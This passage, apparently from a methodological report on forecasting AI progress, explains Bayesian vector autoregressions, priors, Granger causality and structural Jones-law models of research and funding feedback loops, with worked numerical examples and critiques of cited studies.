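Bin Ramli (2026), in *Hyperspherical Semantic Trajectory Analysis*, compares quarterly counts of AI papers and patents from 2016 onwards, shifted against each other by up to 40 quarters. In the best match, patents on neural network layers lead papers by eight years. A delay that long is hard to believe, because Bin Ramli neither differenced nor prewhitened the counts, and an eight-year shift leaves only about ten quarters of overlap. Bin Ramli does difference the data for a separate test of whether growth in paper counts predicts growth in training compute, and finds no significant relationship in any of eight research areas.

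Ziółko, Niedziałkowski and Szyma (2026), in *The Digital-Energy Recomposition of the Kitchin Cycle*, correlate Irish data centres' electricity use with Irish economic growth at lags of up to four quarters in each direction. Each correlation uses 35 to 39 pairs of observations, and none is significant after they correct for the number of tests. The largest, 0.28, is between economic growth and electricity use a year later. In the 16 quarters from 2021, the same-quarter correlation is 0.41, but it disappears when they replace gross domestic product with gross national product, which leaves out profits belonging to foreign owners. They conclude that the sample is too short to determine which series leads.

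*Power Couple?* (2026) relates AI investment to model capability, measured by the MMMU benchmark. It uses three yearly observations each for the United States, China and the European Union to set the demand side of an economic model. It acknowledges that scores near the benchmark's ceiling understate recent progress, and that investment reflects what investors expect customers to pay later. Three yearly observations cannot distinguish a two-quarter delay between investment and capability from a four-quarter one.

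## Bayesian vector autoregressions

A vector autoregression, or VAR, predicts each variable in a group from past values of all of them. The forecaster does not have to decide which variable is the input and which is the output, so a VAR suits a system in which spending and capability affect each other. With quarterly data and one lag, meaning one past value of each variable, the two-variable case is:

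Cₜ = a₀ + a₁ × Cₜ₋₁ + a₂ × Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Sₜ = b₀ + b₁ × Cₜ₋₁ + b₂ × Sₜ₋₁ + fₜ

C and S are the logs of capability and spending, and e and f are the parts of C and S that last quarter's values do not predict. The coefficient a₂ links capability to earlier spending, and b₁ links spending to earlier capability. A forecaster can estimate each equation separately by least squares. To forecast several quarters ahead, the forecaster uses the predictions for each quarter as inputs to the equations for the next.

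Larger VARs need much more data, because each equation has a coefficient for every lag of every variable, plus a constant. Suppose a forecaster adds AI revenue and the price of compute, for a total of four variables, and uses four lags. Each equation then has 4 × 4 + 1 = 17 coefficients. Eight years of quarterly data contain 32 observations, but the first four are used only as lags, which leaves 28 for estimating each equation.

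Even if none of the 16 past values had any predictive power, least squares would seem to explain about 59% of the variation in each variable. In data without trends, the squared errors of new forecasts would be roughly 2.7 times as large as those of forecasts made with the true coefficients, compared with 1.1 times for the two-variable VAR.

Four lags are also too few for AI, because one circuit of the funding loop takes at least six quarters. With eight lags, each equation would have 33 coefficients and only 24 observations, so least squares would have no unique solution.

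### The Minnesota prior

A Bayesian VAR makes up for the shortage of data with a prior, the probability distribution that the forecaster assigns to each coefficient before using the data. Combining the prior with the data produces the posterior distribution, from which the forecaster computes the estimates and intervals.

The best-known choice is the Minnesota prior, which Robert Litterman and colleagues developed around 1980. It starts from the assumption that each variable follows a random walk. The coefficient on a variable's own first lag has a prior mean of 1, and all the others have a prior mean of 0. For growth rates, which persist less, forecasters usually set every mean to 0, as *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility* (2023) explains. The prior variances determine how far the data can move each coefficient from its mean:

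own lag l: λ₁ / l²

lag l of variable j in the equation for variable i: λ₂ × sᵢ² / (l² × sⱼ²)

In *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (2022), λ₁ is larger than λ₂ because a variable's own past usually predicts it best. Dividing by l² reflects the belief that recent values matter more than distant ones. The variances of each variable's unpredictable movements, sᵢ² and sⱼ², correct for differences in units. If forecasts of the ECI typically miss by 2 points and forecasts of log spending by 0.1, the standard deviation for the spending coefficient is 20 times as large as it would be if both missed by the same amount.

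With λ₁ = 0.04, λ₂ = 0.01 and equal variances, the prior standard deviations are:

| Lag in quarters | Variable's own past | Another variable's past |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 0.025 | 0.013 |

This pattern suits most economic series but not AI spending, which affects capability only after a long delay. If new data centres start to improve models after eight quarters, the prior holds the coefficient at that lag close to zero, and the regression will almost certainly miss the effect if the record is short. A forecaster could instead use construction times to set a prior that allows larger coefficients at long lags than at short ones.

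### How a prior can decide the answer

When the prior and the estimation error both follow normal distributions, the posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Suppose the prior for the effect of spending has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the data give an estimate of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.3. The posterior mean is:

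0.4 × 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.04

The forecaster would report almost no effect, with a 95% interval of about −0.15 to 0.23. The estimate from the data alone falls outside that interval. If the standard error were 0.05, the forecaster would report an effect of 0.32 with the same prior.

| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Answer if standard error is 0.3 | Answer if standard error is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
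| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so reducing one from 0.3 to 0.05 takes 36 times as much data. For a sample of 28 quarters, that means about 250 years of data. A Bayesian VAR fitted to AI data should therefore come with results for several priors, since readers could otherwise mistake the forecaster's assumption for a finding.

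Forecasters can also estimate the prior's tightness from the data. *Bayesian Analyses of Structural Vector Autoregressions with Sign, Zero, and Narrative Restrictions* (Wang and Woźniak, 2025) presents software that either fixes the tightness at a conventional value or estimates it along with the other parameters. But the tightness, too, is hard to estimate from a short record. Some newer priors shrink small coefficients strongly and leave large ones mostly unchanged, but according to *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility*, models with these priors do not seem to forecast better than models with sophisticated versions of the Minnesota prior.

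### Priors on long-run relations

Coefficients that each look reasonable can still imply a strange long-run forecast. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2017), in *Priors for the Long Run*, trace the problem to the way VARs treat the first observations. A single series that follows yₜ = c + ρ × yₜ₋₁ + εₜ, with ρ below 1, would take this path if there were no shocks:

yₜ = c / (1 − ρ) + ρᵗ × (y₀ − c / (1 − ρ))

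Without shocks, a stationary first-order autoregression with intercept c and coefficient ρ starts at y₀ and approaches a plateau at c / (1 − ρ). Least squares does not penalize a plateau far from the starting point, so the fitted model can represent a rise caused by random shocks as a predictable approach to that plateau.

For AI, this could determine whether the forecast levels off. Suppose a capability index has gained 76 points in 28 quarters, with slower growth towards the end. If c = 5 and ρ = 0.95, the index is approaching a plateau 100 points above its start and will gain only 18 more points in the next 28 quarters. But a random walk with drift could have taken the same path if its largest positive shocks came early, and its forecast for the next 28 quarters is a gain of another 76 points.

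Giannone and colleagues found the problem in a VAR with seven US economic variables, five lags and forty years of quarterly data. Without an informative prior, the VAR implied that most of the long rise and fall in interest rates had been predictable since 1955. The Minnesota prior at its usual tightness gave similar results.

Their remedy uses economic theory to separate combinations of variables that should keep trending from those that should return to a stable value. For example, output, consumption and investment should share a trend, while the ratio of investment to output should be stable. The prior limits how much the starting level of any combination can explain later movements. This limit is looser for the stable ratios, because a ratio's distance from its normal value should affect later movements. The prior improved forecasts, especially at long horizons.

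In a model of AI investment and capability, the ratio of compute spending to revenue is a natural candidate for a stable combination, since investors are unlikely to fund an ever-growing gap. Theory is less useful for relating spending to capability, because their long-run relation depends on the elasticity that the forecaster wants to estimate, and better algorithms can permanently shift that relation.

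An older alternative is the sum-of-coefficients prior. According to *Bayesian Generalized Network Autoregressive Model with Structured Shrinkage and Persistence Priors* (2026), it favours own-lag coefficients that add up to one and coefficients on other variables that add up to zero. Under the strictest form of this prior, only changes in spending, not its level, help to predict capability. A forecaster who uses that form rules out cointegration before looking at the data.

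### Granger causality

Spending Granger-causes capability if past spending improves a forecast of capability that already uses past capability. In the two-variable VAR, the test is whether a₂ differs from zero or, with more lags, whether any coefficient on past spending does. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, stress that Granger causality is about prediction. If past interest rates help forecast inflation, it does not follow that inflation would respond as forecast if a central bank changed the rate.

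The worked example shows how far apart the two meanings can be. Let both of its equations hold within the same quarter, and suppose that 90% of each capability shock carries over to the next quarter while funding shocks last for only one. The VAR equation for capability is then:

Cₜ = 1.5 × Cₜ₋₁ − 0.75 × Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Past spending has a negative coefficient in the capability equation, although spending raises capability by 0.5. At a given level of capability, high spending last quarter is a sign that temporary funding, rather than a lasting discovery, had raised capability. If instead 90% of both shocks carries over, past spending drops out of the capability equation and past capability drops out of the spending equation. A Granger test would then find no causality in either direction, even though each variable affects the other.

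Investors who act on advance news can also reverse the apparent direction of causation, as in the earlier example of spending that rises before a model's release.

The available tests on AI data are inconclusive even about prediction. Ziółko and colleagues tested whether electricity use by Irish data centres helps to predict Irish economic growth. The smallest p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no relationship, was 0.077. It rose to 0.31 after they corrected for trying four lag lengths. They found even weaker evidence that growth helps to predict electricity use, and the modest signal in the first direction disappeared when they used only the 16 quarters of the AI era.

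VARs can still be used for forecasts that assume business as usual. Another option for short series is a large model pretrained on many other time series, which needs no estimation on AI data. Chen and Wang observe that such models often forecast well but do not naturally show how one variable responds to a shock in another.

### Separating funding shocks from capability shocks

To estimate the effect of an unexpected change in funding, a forecaster must work out what caused the forecast errors e and f. In the worked example their correlation is 0.91, because each shock moves both variables within the quarter. The VAR measures this correlation but cannot divide it between the two directions of causation. All of these combinations fit equally well:

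| Effect of capability on spending within the quarter | Effect of spending on capability within the quarter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.96 | 0.25 |
| 1.04 | 0 |

A forecaster who uses identification by ordering is choosing the top or bottom row. The forecaster puts the variables in a sequence and assumes that, within a quarter, each one responds only to shocks in itself and in those before it. Putting spending first assumes that investors never respond to a release in the same quarter, and in the worked example it gives the biased slope of 0.79 again. Putting capability first assumes that new spending cannot improve released models within the quarter.

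The second assumption is more believable for real quarterly data. It still fails to separate the two shocks if investors know about a model before its release, because their early spending then appears in the VAR as a funding shock.

Sign restrictions use weaker assumptions, which concern only the direction of effects. If the forecaster assumes that more spending never lowers capability, that better models never lower spending, and that the feedback does not explode, the effect of spending could be anything from 0 to 0.79, and more data would not narrow this range. Wang and Woźniak note that the data do not update the part of the model that selects a point within such a range, so the prior determines which values look most likely.

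A third variable can help separate the two shocks if they move it in opposite directions. One possibility is the interest rate on AI companies' debt. When lenders become more willing to lend, spending rises and the rate falls, whereas a better AI model makes companies want to borrow more, which should raise the rate. But better models can also reassure lenders, as Anthropic's revenue growth did, and then both shocks lower the rate.

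Historical events can add further restrictions. In *Sharpening Identification in Large Structural VARs Using Narrative Restrictions*, Berend and Prüser (2026) study 39 American economic variables from 1977 to 2019. They combine 139 restrictions on signs and relative sizes with ten based on events in particular quarters, such as a negative oil-supply shock at the start of the Gulf War in 1990. Adding those ten made the estimated responses more precise.

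AI has fewer events with such a clear interpretation. For example, DeepSeek's release of R1 in early 2025 does not clearly justify requiring a positive capability shock at that date. R1 only roughly matched an existing model, so an index of the best model's capability need not have risen.

### Forecasts for an assumed spending path

A VAR can also produce a conditional forecast, which gives the expected path of capability if spending follows an assumed path. The usual method finds the most likely combination of shocks that would produce that spending. If spending in the worked example is one unit above its forecast, the most likely combination is a capability shock of 0.29 and a funding shock of 0.37, which together raise capability by 0.79. If the forecaster instead allows only funding shocks, capability rises by 0.5.

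As before, the right choice depends on why spending rises. The second forecast is possible only if the forecaster has identified the funding shocks.

Scenarios that depart from past behaviour for a long time cause another problem. Holding spending below its usual path for two years in a VAR requires a negative funding shock in nearly every quarter. If shocks are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability of eight negative shocks in a row is 1 in 256. Investors would surely realise that something had changed and behave differently, but the equations assume that they would be surprised again each quarter.

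### What a long record allows: green technology

The closest worked case is *Becoming Green* (Jaulín and Ramos, 2025), which estimates how the American economy responds to news about green technology, using quarterly data for 1961–2016. Jaulín and Ramos value each patent by how much the company's share price rises when it receives the patent, then add up the values of green patents in each quarter to form an index of the news. A second index covers all other patents.

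Their VAR has four lags and includes the two indices and nine economic variables, among them productivity, investment and share prices. All the variables are in log levels to allow for possible cointegration. The prior is a standard normal-inverse-Wishart, which combines a normal distribution for the coefficients with an inverse-Wishart distribution for the variances and covariances of the errors.

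They begin by placing the green index first in the order, which assumes that only news about green technology can move it unexpectedly within a quarter. After such news, investment, output and hours worked rise well before productivity does. They then use both indices to isolate the part of green news shared with other technology news, which accounts for 43% of the variance in green news. After a shock to this shared part, investment rises immediately, but productivity does not clearly improve for seven or eight quarters.

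This pattern would mislead an AI forecaster. Investment comes before the productivity gain, but Jaulín and Ramos interpret both as responses to earlier news.

The part specific to green technology instead raises consumer prices persistently and lowers share prices, which the paper attributes to expectations of stricter climate policy. The response of consumer prices disappears when a measure of energy efficiency is added to the VAR. A result can therefore depend on whether a single variable is included, and the short AI record allows few such checks.

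### VARs that include AI

The nearest equivalent for AI is *AI News Shocks and the Macroeconomy*, by Evgenidis and Fasianos (2025). They trained a classifier to find AI patents among about 543,000 filed in the United Kingdom since 1982. To remove patenting that reflected the economic outlook, they regressed growth in AI patenting on its own past values and on Bank of England forecasts. They used the unexplained part as an instrument in a Bayesian VAR with nine variables and four lags, covering 1971 to 2022.

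After a typical AI news shock, the rise in investment across the economy peaks at 0.6% after about six quarters. Productivity rises within the first quarter. The patent measure is a weak point because the classifier wrongly labelled 23% of the non-AI patents in its test set as AI. If a tenth of all patents were about AI and the error rates stayed the same, about 70% of the patents labelled as AI would not be about AI.

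American evidence suggests a much longer delay. Gazzani and Natoli (2024), in *The macroeconomic effects of AI innovation*, use monthly patent data for 1980–2019 and find that productivity peaks five years after the shock. They chose local projections over a VAR because they expected the delays to be long and variable. A local projection regresses an outcome several periods ahead directly on today's shock, so it does not compound errors in short-run equations as a VAR can. Its intervals are usually wider, as Evgenidis and Fasianos found when they tried both methods.

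In *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, Reyes (2026) applies a VAR with an instrument to newspaper coverage and finds that greater uncertainty about AI lowers share prices, hours worked and wages.

No published VAR appears to join a measure of AI capability to AI spending. The three yearly observations per region in *Power Couple?* would leave only two after one lag, fewer than the three coefficients in each equation of the simplest VAR. Even eight years of quarterly AI data would compare poorly with the records behind the patent studies:

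| VAR | Usable quarters | Coefficients per equation | Quarters per coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaulín and Ramos | 220 | 45 | 4.9 |
| Evgenidis and Fasianos | 204 | 37 | 5.5 |
| Four AI variables, eight years | 28 | 17 | 1.6 |

### When the way labs are funded changes

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that the coefficients in models like these depend partly on how people make decisions, so a new policy that changes those decisions can also change the coefficients. This is known as the Lucas critique.

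Suppose that investors have been funding AI labs according to S = 0.8 × C plus a funding shock, and that capability follows the one-quarter equation used earlier for transfer functions:

Cₜ = 0.6 × Cₜ₋₁ + 0.2 × Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ

An advance in capability attracts investment that helps sustain it, and 33% of the advance remains after four quarters. If a government took over the labs and fixed their budgets five years ahead, an advance would no longer attract investment, and only 13% of it would remain after four quarters. A VAR estimated on data from the investor-funded years would still predict that 33% remains.

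In this case the forecaster could keep the capability equation and replace only the spending equation, unless investors had been acting on advance news. If they had, the capability equation would change as well, because budgets fixed five years ahead would carry no information about coming discoveries. In the earlier example of anticipation, the slope would fall from 0.79 to 0.5.

One reply to Lucas is to let the coefficients vary over time. *Time-Varying Identification of Structural Vector Autoregressions* (Camehl and Woźniak, 2025) does this for American monetary policy from 1960 to 2024. Its model switches between two regimes, each with its own coefficients, and uses the data to select the identifying assumptions for each. One regime mostly covers the years before 2000, and the other mostly covers later years, including the financial crisis and the pandemic. Camehl and Woźniak had more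 than 700 months of data to tell the two regimes apart.

Other models let every coefficient drift a little each period. *Large Hybrid Time-Varying Parameter VARs* (2022) emphasises that this requires a strong prior. Drift also limits how much a longer record helps, because old observations reflect coefficients that have since changed. Suppose 28 quarters of data would give a standard error of 0.3 if the effect of spending were constant. If the effect instead drifts by about 0.05 a quarter, the standard error for its current value stays above about 0.28, however long the record.

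The coefficients in AI data probably change over time. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relates technology share prices to productivity, investment in information technology and patents. Its tests reject constant coefficients in both the dot-com era and the AI boom.

Time-varying coefficients also adjust to a change in funding only after it has happened. A forecaster would need several years of data from government-funded labs to estimate how those labs behave, but a government deciding whether to take over labs needs the forecast before it decides.

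## Models that write the feedback down as equations

A structural model is a set of equations that each describe one cause or decision. One equation might relate research to better algorithms, another algorithms and compute to capability, and a third capability to budgets. The forecaster can change one equation and keep the others. For example, they can write a new budget equation for government-run labs, even without any data on such labs. They can also take the parameters from company accounts, experiments or other industries, so they do not have to estimate them all from a few dozen quarters of AI data.

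### The Jones law

Many structural models of AI progress use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the productivity of a whole economy:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

A is the level of a technology. For AI it is usually algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the compute needed for a given capability halves. I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. One per cent more research speeds up progress by λ per cent. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. One per cent more efficiency slows further progress by β per cent, because researchers have already found the easiest improvements.

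If research input grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A eventually settles at λ / β times that rate. The ratio λ / β is the return to research, r. If research input and efficiency both triple every year, r is 1, and a forecaster who expects research input to keep tripling can predict that efficiency will too, without knowing λ and β separately.

A forecaster who expects research input to stop growing also needs β. If the input stays constant from now on and efficiency is now growing at rate g, efficiency will have multiplied by (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β) after t years. All three rows below have an r of 1 and fit the same past record.

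| λ and β | Efficiency after 5 years if research keeps tripling | If research stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 243× | 32× |
| 0.5 | 243× | 14× |
| 1 | 243× | 6.5× |

### Fitting the law to data

Erdil and colleagues surveyed ways of estimating these parameters. The law has three unknowns, and each pair of successive readings of A gives one equation, so a forecaster needs at least four readings to estimate the unknowns and more to measure random error.

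In practice the requirement is much higher because research and technology tend to rise together. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues assembled 67 annual figures for American productivity and the number of researchers, and the logs of the two series have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this makes the 67 figures equivalent to about three for estimating λ and β separately. The ratio r is easier to estimate, as the table above suggests.

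The results also depend on the noise model, the part of the equation that describes luck. In one version, each unit of research has its own luck, so much of it averages out in a large research effort. In another, all research done at the same moment shares the same luck. Erdil and colleagues found that this choice substantially changes the estimates. Sudden jumps in efficiency can also bias the estimates if the model allows only small, normally distributed shocks. The chess program Stockfish's efficiency jumped when it adopted a small neural network in 2020, so Erdil and colleagues used a distribution in which large upward jumps sometimes happen. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 poses the same problem for AI.

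A more basic test is whether including the research input fits the data better than a model in which λ is zero and progress continues regardless of research. For American productivity, the improvement had a p-value of 0.13, which is too weak to reject a λ of zero. Evidence that more researchers raised American productivity therefore has to come from elsewhere. Erdil and colleagues report that input measures often fail this test.

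Stockfish passed, with a p-value of 0.004 for the number of tests its developers ran. The model with inputs also predicted the last fifth of the record slightly better. But without an instrument, this result does not rule out feedback.

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of the output by that of the input, but this can be far off. For Stockfish, it gives 55% / 23%, or 2.4, while the full model gives 0.82, with a standard error of 0.15. The simple method assumes that growth has already settled at its long-run rate. With an r of 0.82, that rate would be only about 19% a year if testing kept growing by 23%, and Stockfish's efficiency was growing by 55%.

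For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had data only on total progress over about a decade and the number of authors publishing in the field. They combined these data with a wide prior on r, with a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.

| Field | r by dividing growth rates | Bayesian estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
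| Logic solvers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

One observation narrows the interval this much only because the calculation assumes the Jones law. The calculation cannot test that law, or whether the number of authors is the right input. In a new field, a narrow measure such as the staff of the leading projects can grow much faster than a broad one such as all researchers working on related problems, and faster input growth lowers the estimate of r. A count of people also leaves out the compute they use for experiments. Total spending includes that compute, but if extra money mostly raises salaries, doubling spending buys much less than twice the research.

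### Elasticities from company accounts

A forecaster can calculate λ or a similar elasticity from companies' spending instead of fitting it. Suppose a lab spends $8 billion a year on researchers and $2 billion on computing, and 1% more of both would produce 1% more research. That increase would cost $100 million, of which $20 million would go to computing. If the lab minimises its costs, the last dollar spent on each produces the same amount of research, because otherwise the lab would move money from one to the other. The $20 million therefore produces a fifth of the gain, or 0.2% more research. The elasticity of research with respect to computing is thus 0.2, which equals computing's share of the budget.

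Douglas and Verstyuk used this reasoning to get their elasticity of 0.20 for computing capital, and put it into a production function:

output = productivity × (computing capital)^0.2 × (researchers)^0.8

They compared the result with six measures of AI progress. The number of observations ranged from 9 for a language-modelling benchmark to 26 for the number of papers published each year. For each measure, they fitted only a constant that sets the height of the curve. Computing capital doubled about every two years. With an elasticity of 0.2, that growth alone doubles output about every ten years. Papers and patents grew at roughly that rate over the whole period.

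The benchmark measures grew much faster, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that the mismatch comes from their input series, which assumes that AI research uses a constant fraction of American computing. Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022, so the fraction probably grew. If AI computing instead doubled every six months, as training compute did in those years, an elasticity of 0.2 would imply a doubling every 2.5 years. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the misfit, and a forecaster who can choose the input series at that point can defend almost any elasticity. It also makes the fit to the number of papers worse.

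The answer also depends on whose cost figures the forecaster uses. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. By the same reasoning, all the other inputs together would have an elasticity of about two thirds, more than three times the figure for American research services.

The method assumes that AI labs minimise costs, which they may not do. A lab that cannot buy as many chips as it wants spends too little on computing, so computing's budget share understates its elasticity. A lab that has ordered too many chips spends too much, so the share overstates it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that budget shares still reflect what a company believes its inputs are worth. But the method then measures managers' opinion of the technology rather than the technology itself, and that opinion may be well informed but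 could also be wrong in the same way at every lab.

### Multiplying elasticities around the loop

The Jones law becomes a model of feedback once AI itself does some of the research. Cunningham and colleagues draw each variable as a point and each effect as an arrow with an elasticity, then multiply the elasticities along each loop. In the research loop, 1% more algorithmic efficiency raises capability by c per cent, and 1% more capability raises the rate of discovery by d per cent. Progress therefore speeds up by c × d per cent. It also slows down by β per cent, because the remaining improvements are harder to find. Growth accelerates if the first effect is larger:

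(c × d) / β > 1

They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress speeds up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay the same. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic does not by itself meet this definition, because the company's spending on compute was also multiplying.

The funding loops add two terms:

(c × d) / β + y × (m + n) + (c × y × w) / β > 1

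Here y is the budget elasticity, the percentage by which a lab's budget rises when capability rises by 1%. m and n are the elasticities of capability with respect to training compute and data, and w is the elasticity of discovery with respect to the compute researchers use for experiments and running AI models. The second term represents the loop in which better models bring in money for more training compute and data. The third represents the loop in which that money pays for research compute, which leads to better algorithms. The formula assumes that a 1% larger budget buys new compute and data 1% faster.

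The threshold of 1 means something different here than in the worked example, where the product of the two elasticities was 0.4 and each round of feedback was smaller than the last. In this model compute and algorithms accumulate, so capability keeps growing even if the total is below 1, but the growth slows unless something outside the loops, such as the number of human researchers, keeps rising.

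Cunningham and colleagues put numbers only into the research loop, which they split into three factors:

return to research × gain in research productivity per ECI point × ECI points per unit of log compute > 1

The first factor is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Both are assumed to triple each year, so this factor is 1. The third factor comes from a regression of ECI scores on training compute and is about 6.5, which is equivalent to 4.5 ECI points per doubling of compute. Using this value assumes that a better algorithm helps exactly as much as the equivalent increase in compute. For the product of the three factors to exceed 1, the second must exceed 1/6.5, which means that each additional ECI point has to make research at least 15% more productive.

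They have almost no direct evidence on that factor. For a rough estimate, they start from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. The best models then gained 16 ECI points, and Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point, well below 15%. They think the fourfold figure is too high, and speeding up engineers' tasks speeds up research by less, since research also needs compute. But an average over 16 points could understate the latest gains, because AI has probably become more useful with each point.

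The threshold of 15% is less secure than it looks. It uses a single estimate of algorithmic progress, and published estimates differ widely.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research | Gain per ECI point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5× | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, which uses Anson Ho's best guess, a gain of 9% per point would be enough for an acceleration. Faster growth in research inputs raises this threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, so inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold. The threshold would also rise if many algorithmic improvements work only with growing compute, as the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest.

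A second method supports the conclusion that the research loop is still too weak. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, a one-point gain in ECI is worth the same as a 15% to 30% increase in compute for running AI models. If labs minimise costs, the gain in research productivity is that percentage times the share of research spending that goes to running models. For the productivity gain to reach 15%, that share would have to be at least half, or the entire budget at the lower estimate. No lab has published the share, but half would be surprisingly high, since running models for research was probably a small use of compute until coding agents became common.

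### How much budgets would have to respond

The conclusion about the research loop leaves out funding. The full condition includes five more elasticities, and only one of them, the effect of training compute on capability, has been measured much. The budget elasticity matters most because it appears in both funding terms.

We can at least calculate how much a lab's budget would have to rise per ECI point to bring the total to 1. The table gives the results if we keep the 6.5 points and the return to research of 1, ignore data, and assume that compute makes up two thirds of research spending.

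| Gain in research productivity per ECI point | Strength of the research loop | Budget rise needed if extra money buys only training compute | If it also buys research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 15% | 9% |
| 5% | 0.33 | 10% | 6% |
| 9% | 0.59 | 6% | 4% |

OpenAI's compute spending has been growing by about 8% for each point on the ECI. If capability caused all of that growth, the funding loops would be strong enough in two of the three rows when the money also buys research compute. If capability caused a quarter of it, they would be too weak in every row. We can't tell which case is closer to the truth, because nobody has measured how much extra money investors provide when a model improves. So even if the calculation of 9% against 15% is right, it doesn't show whether the whole system is accelerating.

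Cunningham and colleagues note that y can describe either a single company or the whole economy. The economy's response to better AI seems small so far. In a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. A single lab's response is clearly positive, because better models bring in revenue and outside investment.

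The two kinds of loop may also depend on different skills. AI could become much better at narrow, easily checked tasks, such as speeding up training code, without improving much at the work most customers pay for. The research loop would then strengthen while the budget elasticity fell, and a single capability index would not show the difference.

Even a correct estimate of the budget elasticity would be subject to the Lucas critique, because a new policy or a change in expectations could suddenly alter the elasticity.

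### Investment as a choice about the future

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, replaces the budget elasticity with the decisions of an imaginary planner for the world economy. The planner divides each year's output between consumption and investment in computing hardware, hardware research, software research, and ordinary capital. It chooses the split for every year at once to maximise the value of present and future consumption. Investment today therefore depends on the capability the planner expects later, and can rise years before that capability arrives.

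The rest of the model describes the effects of this investment. Hardware and software efficiency each follow a Jones law, with research spending as the input. Better software improves all existing compute, but hardware advances affect only new purchases. As compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest.

*GATE* makes rapid expansion cost extra, which stops the planner from waiting until the last moment and buying everything at once. It assumes that the cost of adding compute rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion. With a cubic formula and an adjustment time of one year, adding compute at a rate equal to the existing stock per year costs 2.3 times the normal price, and doubling that rate raises the cost to 4.3 times. About 30% of the hardware also wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

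In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much compute will automate each task. An optional version adds uncertainty about whether automation will continue or level off. Suppose a $10 billion data centre would earn $18 billion if automation continues and $4 billion if it levels off. It is worth building if the chance of continued progress is above about 43%, so news that raises the chance from 40% to 50% would start construction even if capability had not changed. A fixed rule such as S = 0.8 × C cannot account for the effect of such news.

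A forward-looking planner also responds to announced policies. If a government announces a cap on training runs, the planner can cut investment before the cap takes effect.

But a planner is a poor substitute for competing companies. Companies invest too little in research if rivals can copy the results, and *GATE* has an option that lowers the perceived return for this reason. Companies may also invest too much to beat their rivals, which *GATE* leaves out. It also has no interest rates or share prices, so the event studies of model releases cannot test it. *GATE* sets the share of tasks that AI can already do so that its modeled spending on compute matches actual spending in the first year. Like the calculation by Wachter and Wachter, this infers what AI can do from what companies spend, so the match is not evidence for the model.

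Other models fix the growth of compute in advance. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that race for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to use for research, but its total compute doubles every six months whatever it does. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months if labs use half their compute for research and 22 months if they use a quarter, because growing compute makes up for most of the cut.

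The delay is that small only because the model assumes investors do not react to slower progress. If they reacted by doubling compute only once a year, the same equations would give about 29 months. The assumption matters even more for Gan's main result, in which a common rule for all labs stretches the 18 months to 69. Investors would have to keep doubling compute every six months for almost six years, increasing it about 2,900-fold, while progress was far slower than in a race.

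Fixing compute is reasonable for isolating how rivalry affects labs' use of a given stock of chips, as Gan wants to do. It also suits conditional forecasts, such as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's forecast of time horizons under a compute slowdown. It is unsuitable for predicting how a slowdown in capability would affect funding, because it rules out any effect by assumption.

### Do the assumptions replace evidence?

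Critics can object that these models only return what their builders put in. *GATE* requires an estimate of how much compute would automate the entire economy, which nobody knows. The lower the figure a user enters, the earlier the model predicts automation, however sophisticated its equations are.

The usual reply is that the assumptions are at least visible, and anyone can change them. A vector autoregression also needs assumptions to separate funding shocks from capability shocks, but they can be hard to spot in the order of the variables or the tightness of a prior. In the research-loop calculation, replacing a threefold rate of algorithmic progress with a tenfold one takes a minute and reverses the conclusion. This shows that the rate is worth measuring better.

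Equations also make it easier to notice when a model's assumptions conflict. Gan set the importance of winning the race so that labs would choose to use half their compute for research. For races shorter than about 13 months, no value produced that choice, so the assumed speed was inconsistent with the assumed motives.

Varying the numbers does not test the equations themselves, however. Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple ones, with A for algorithmic efficiency and T for training compute:

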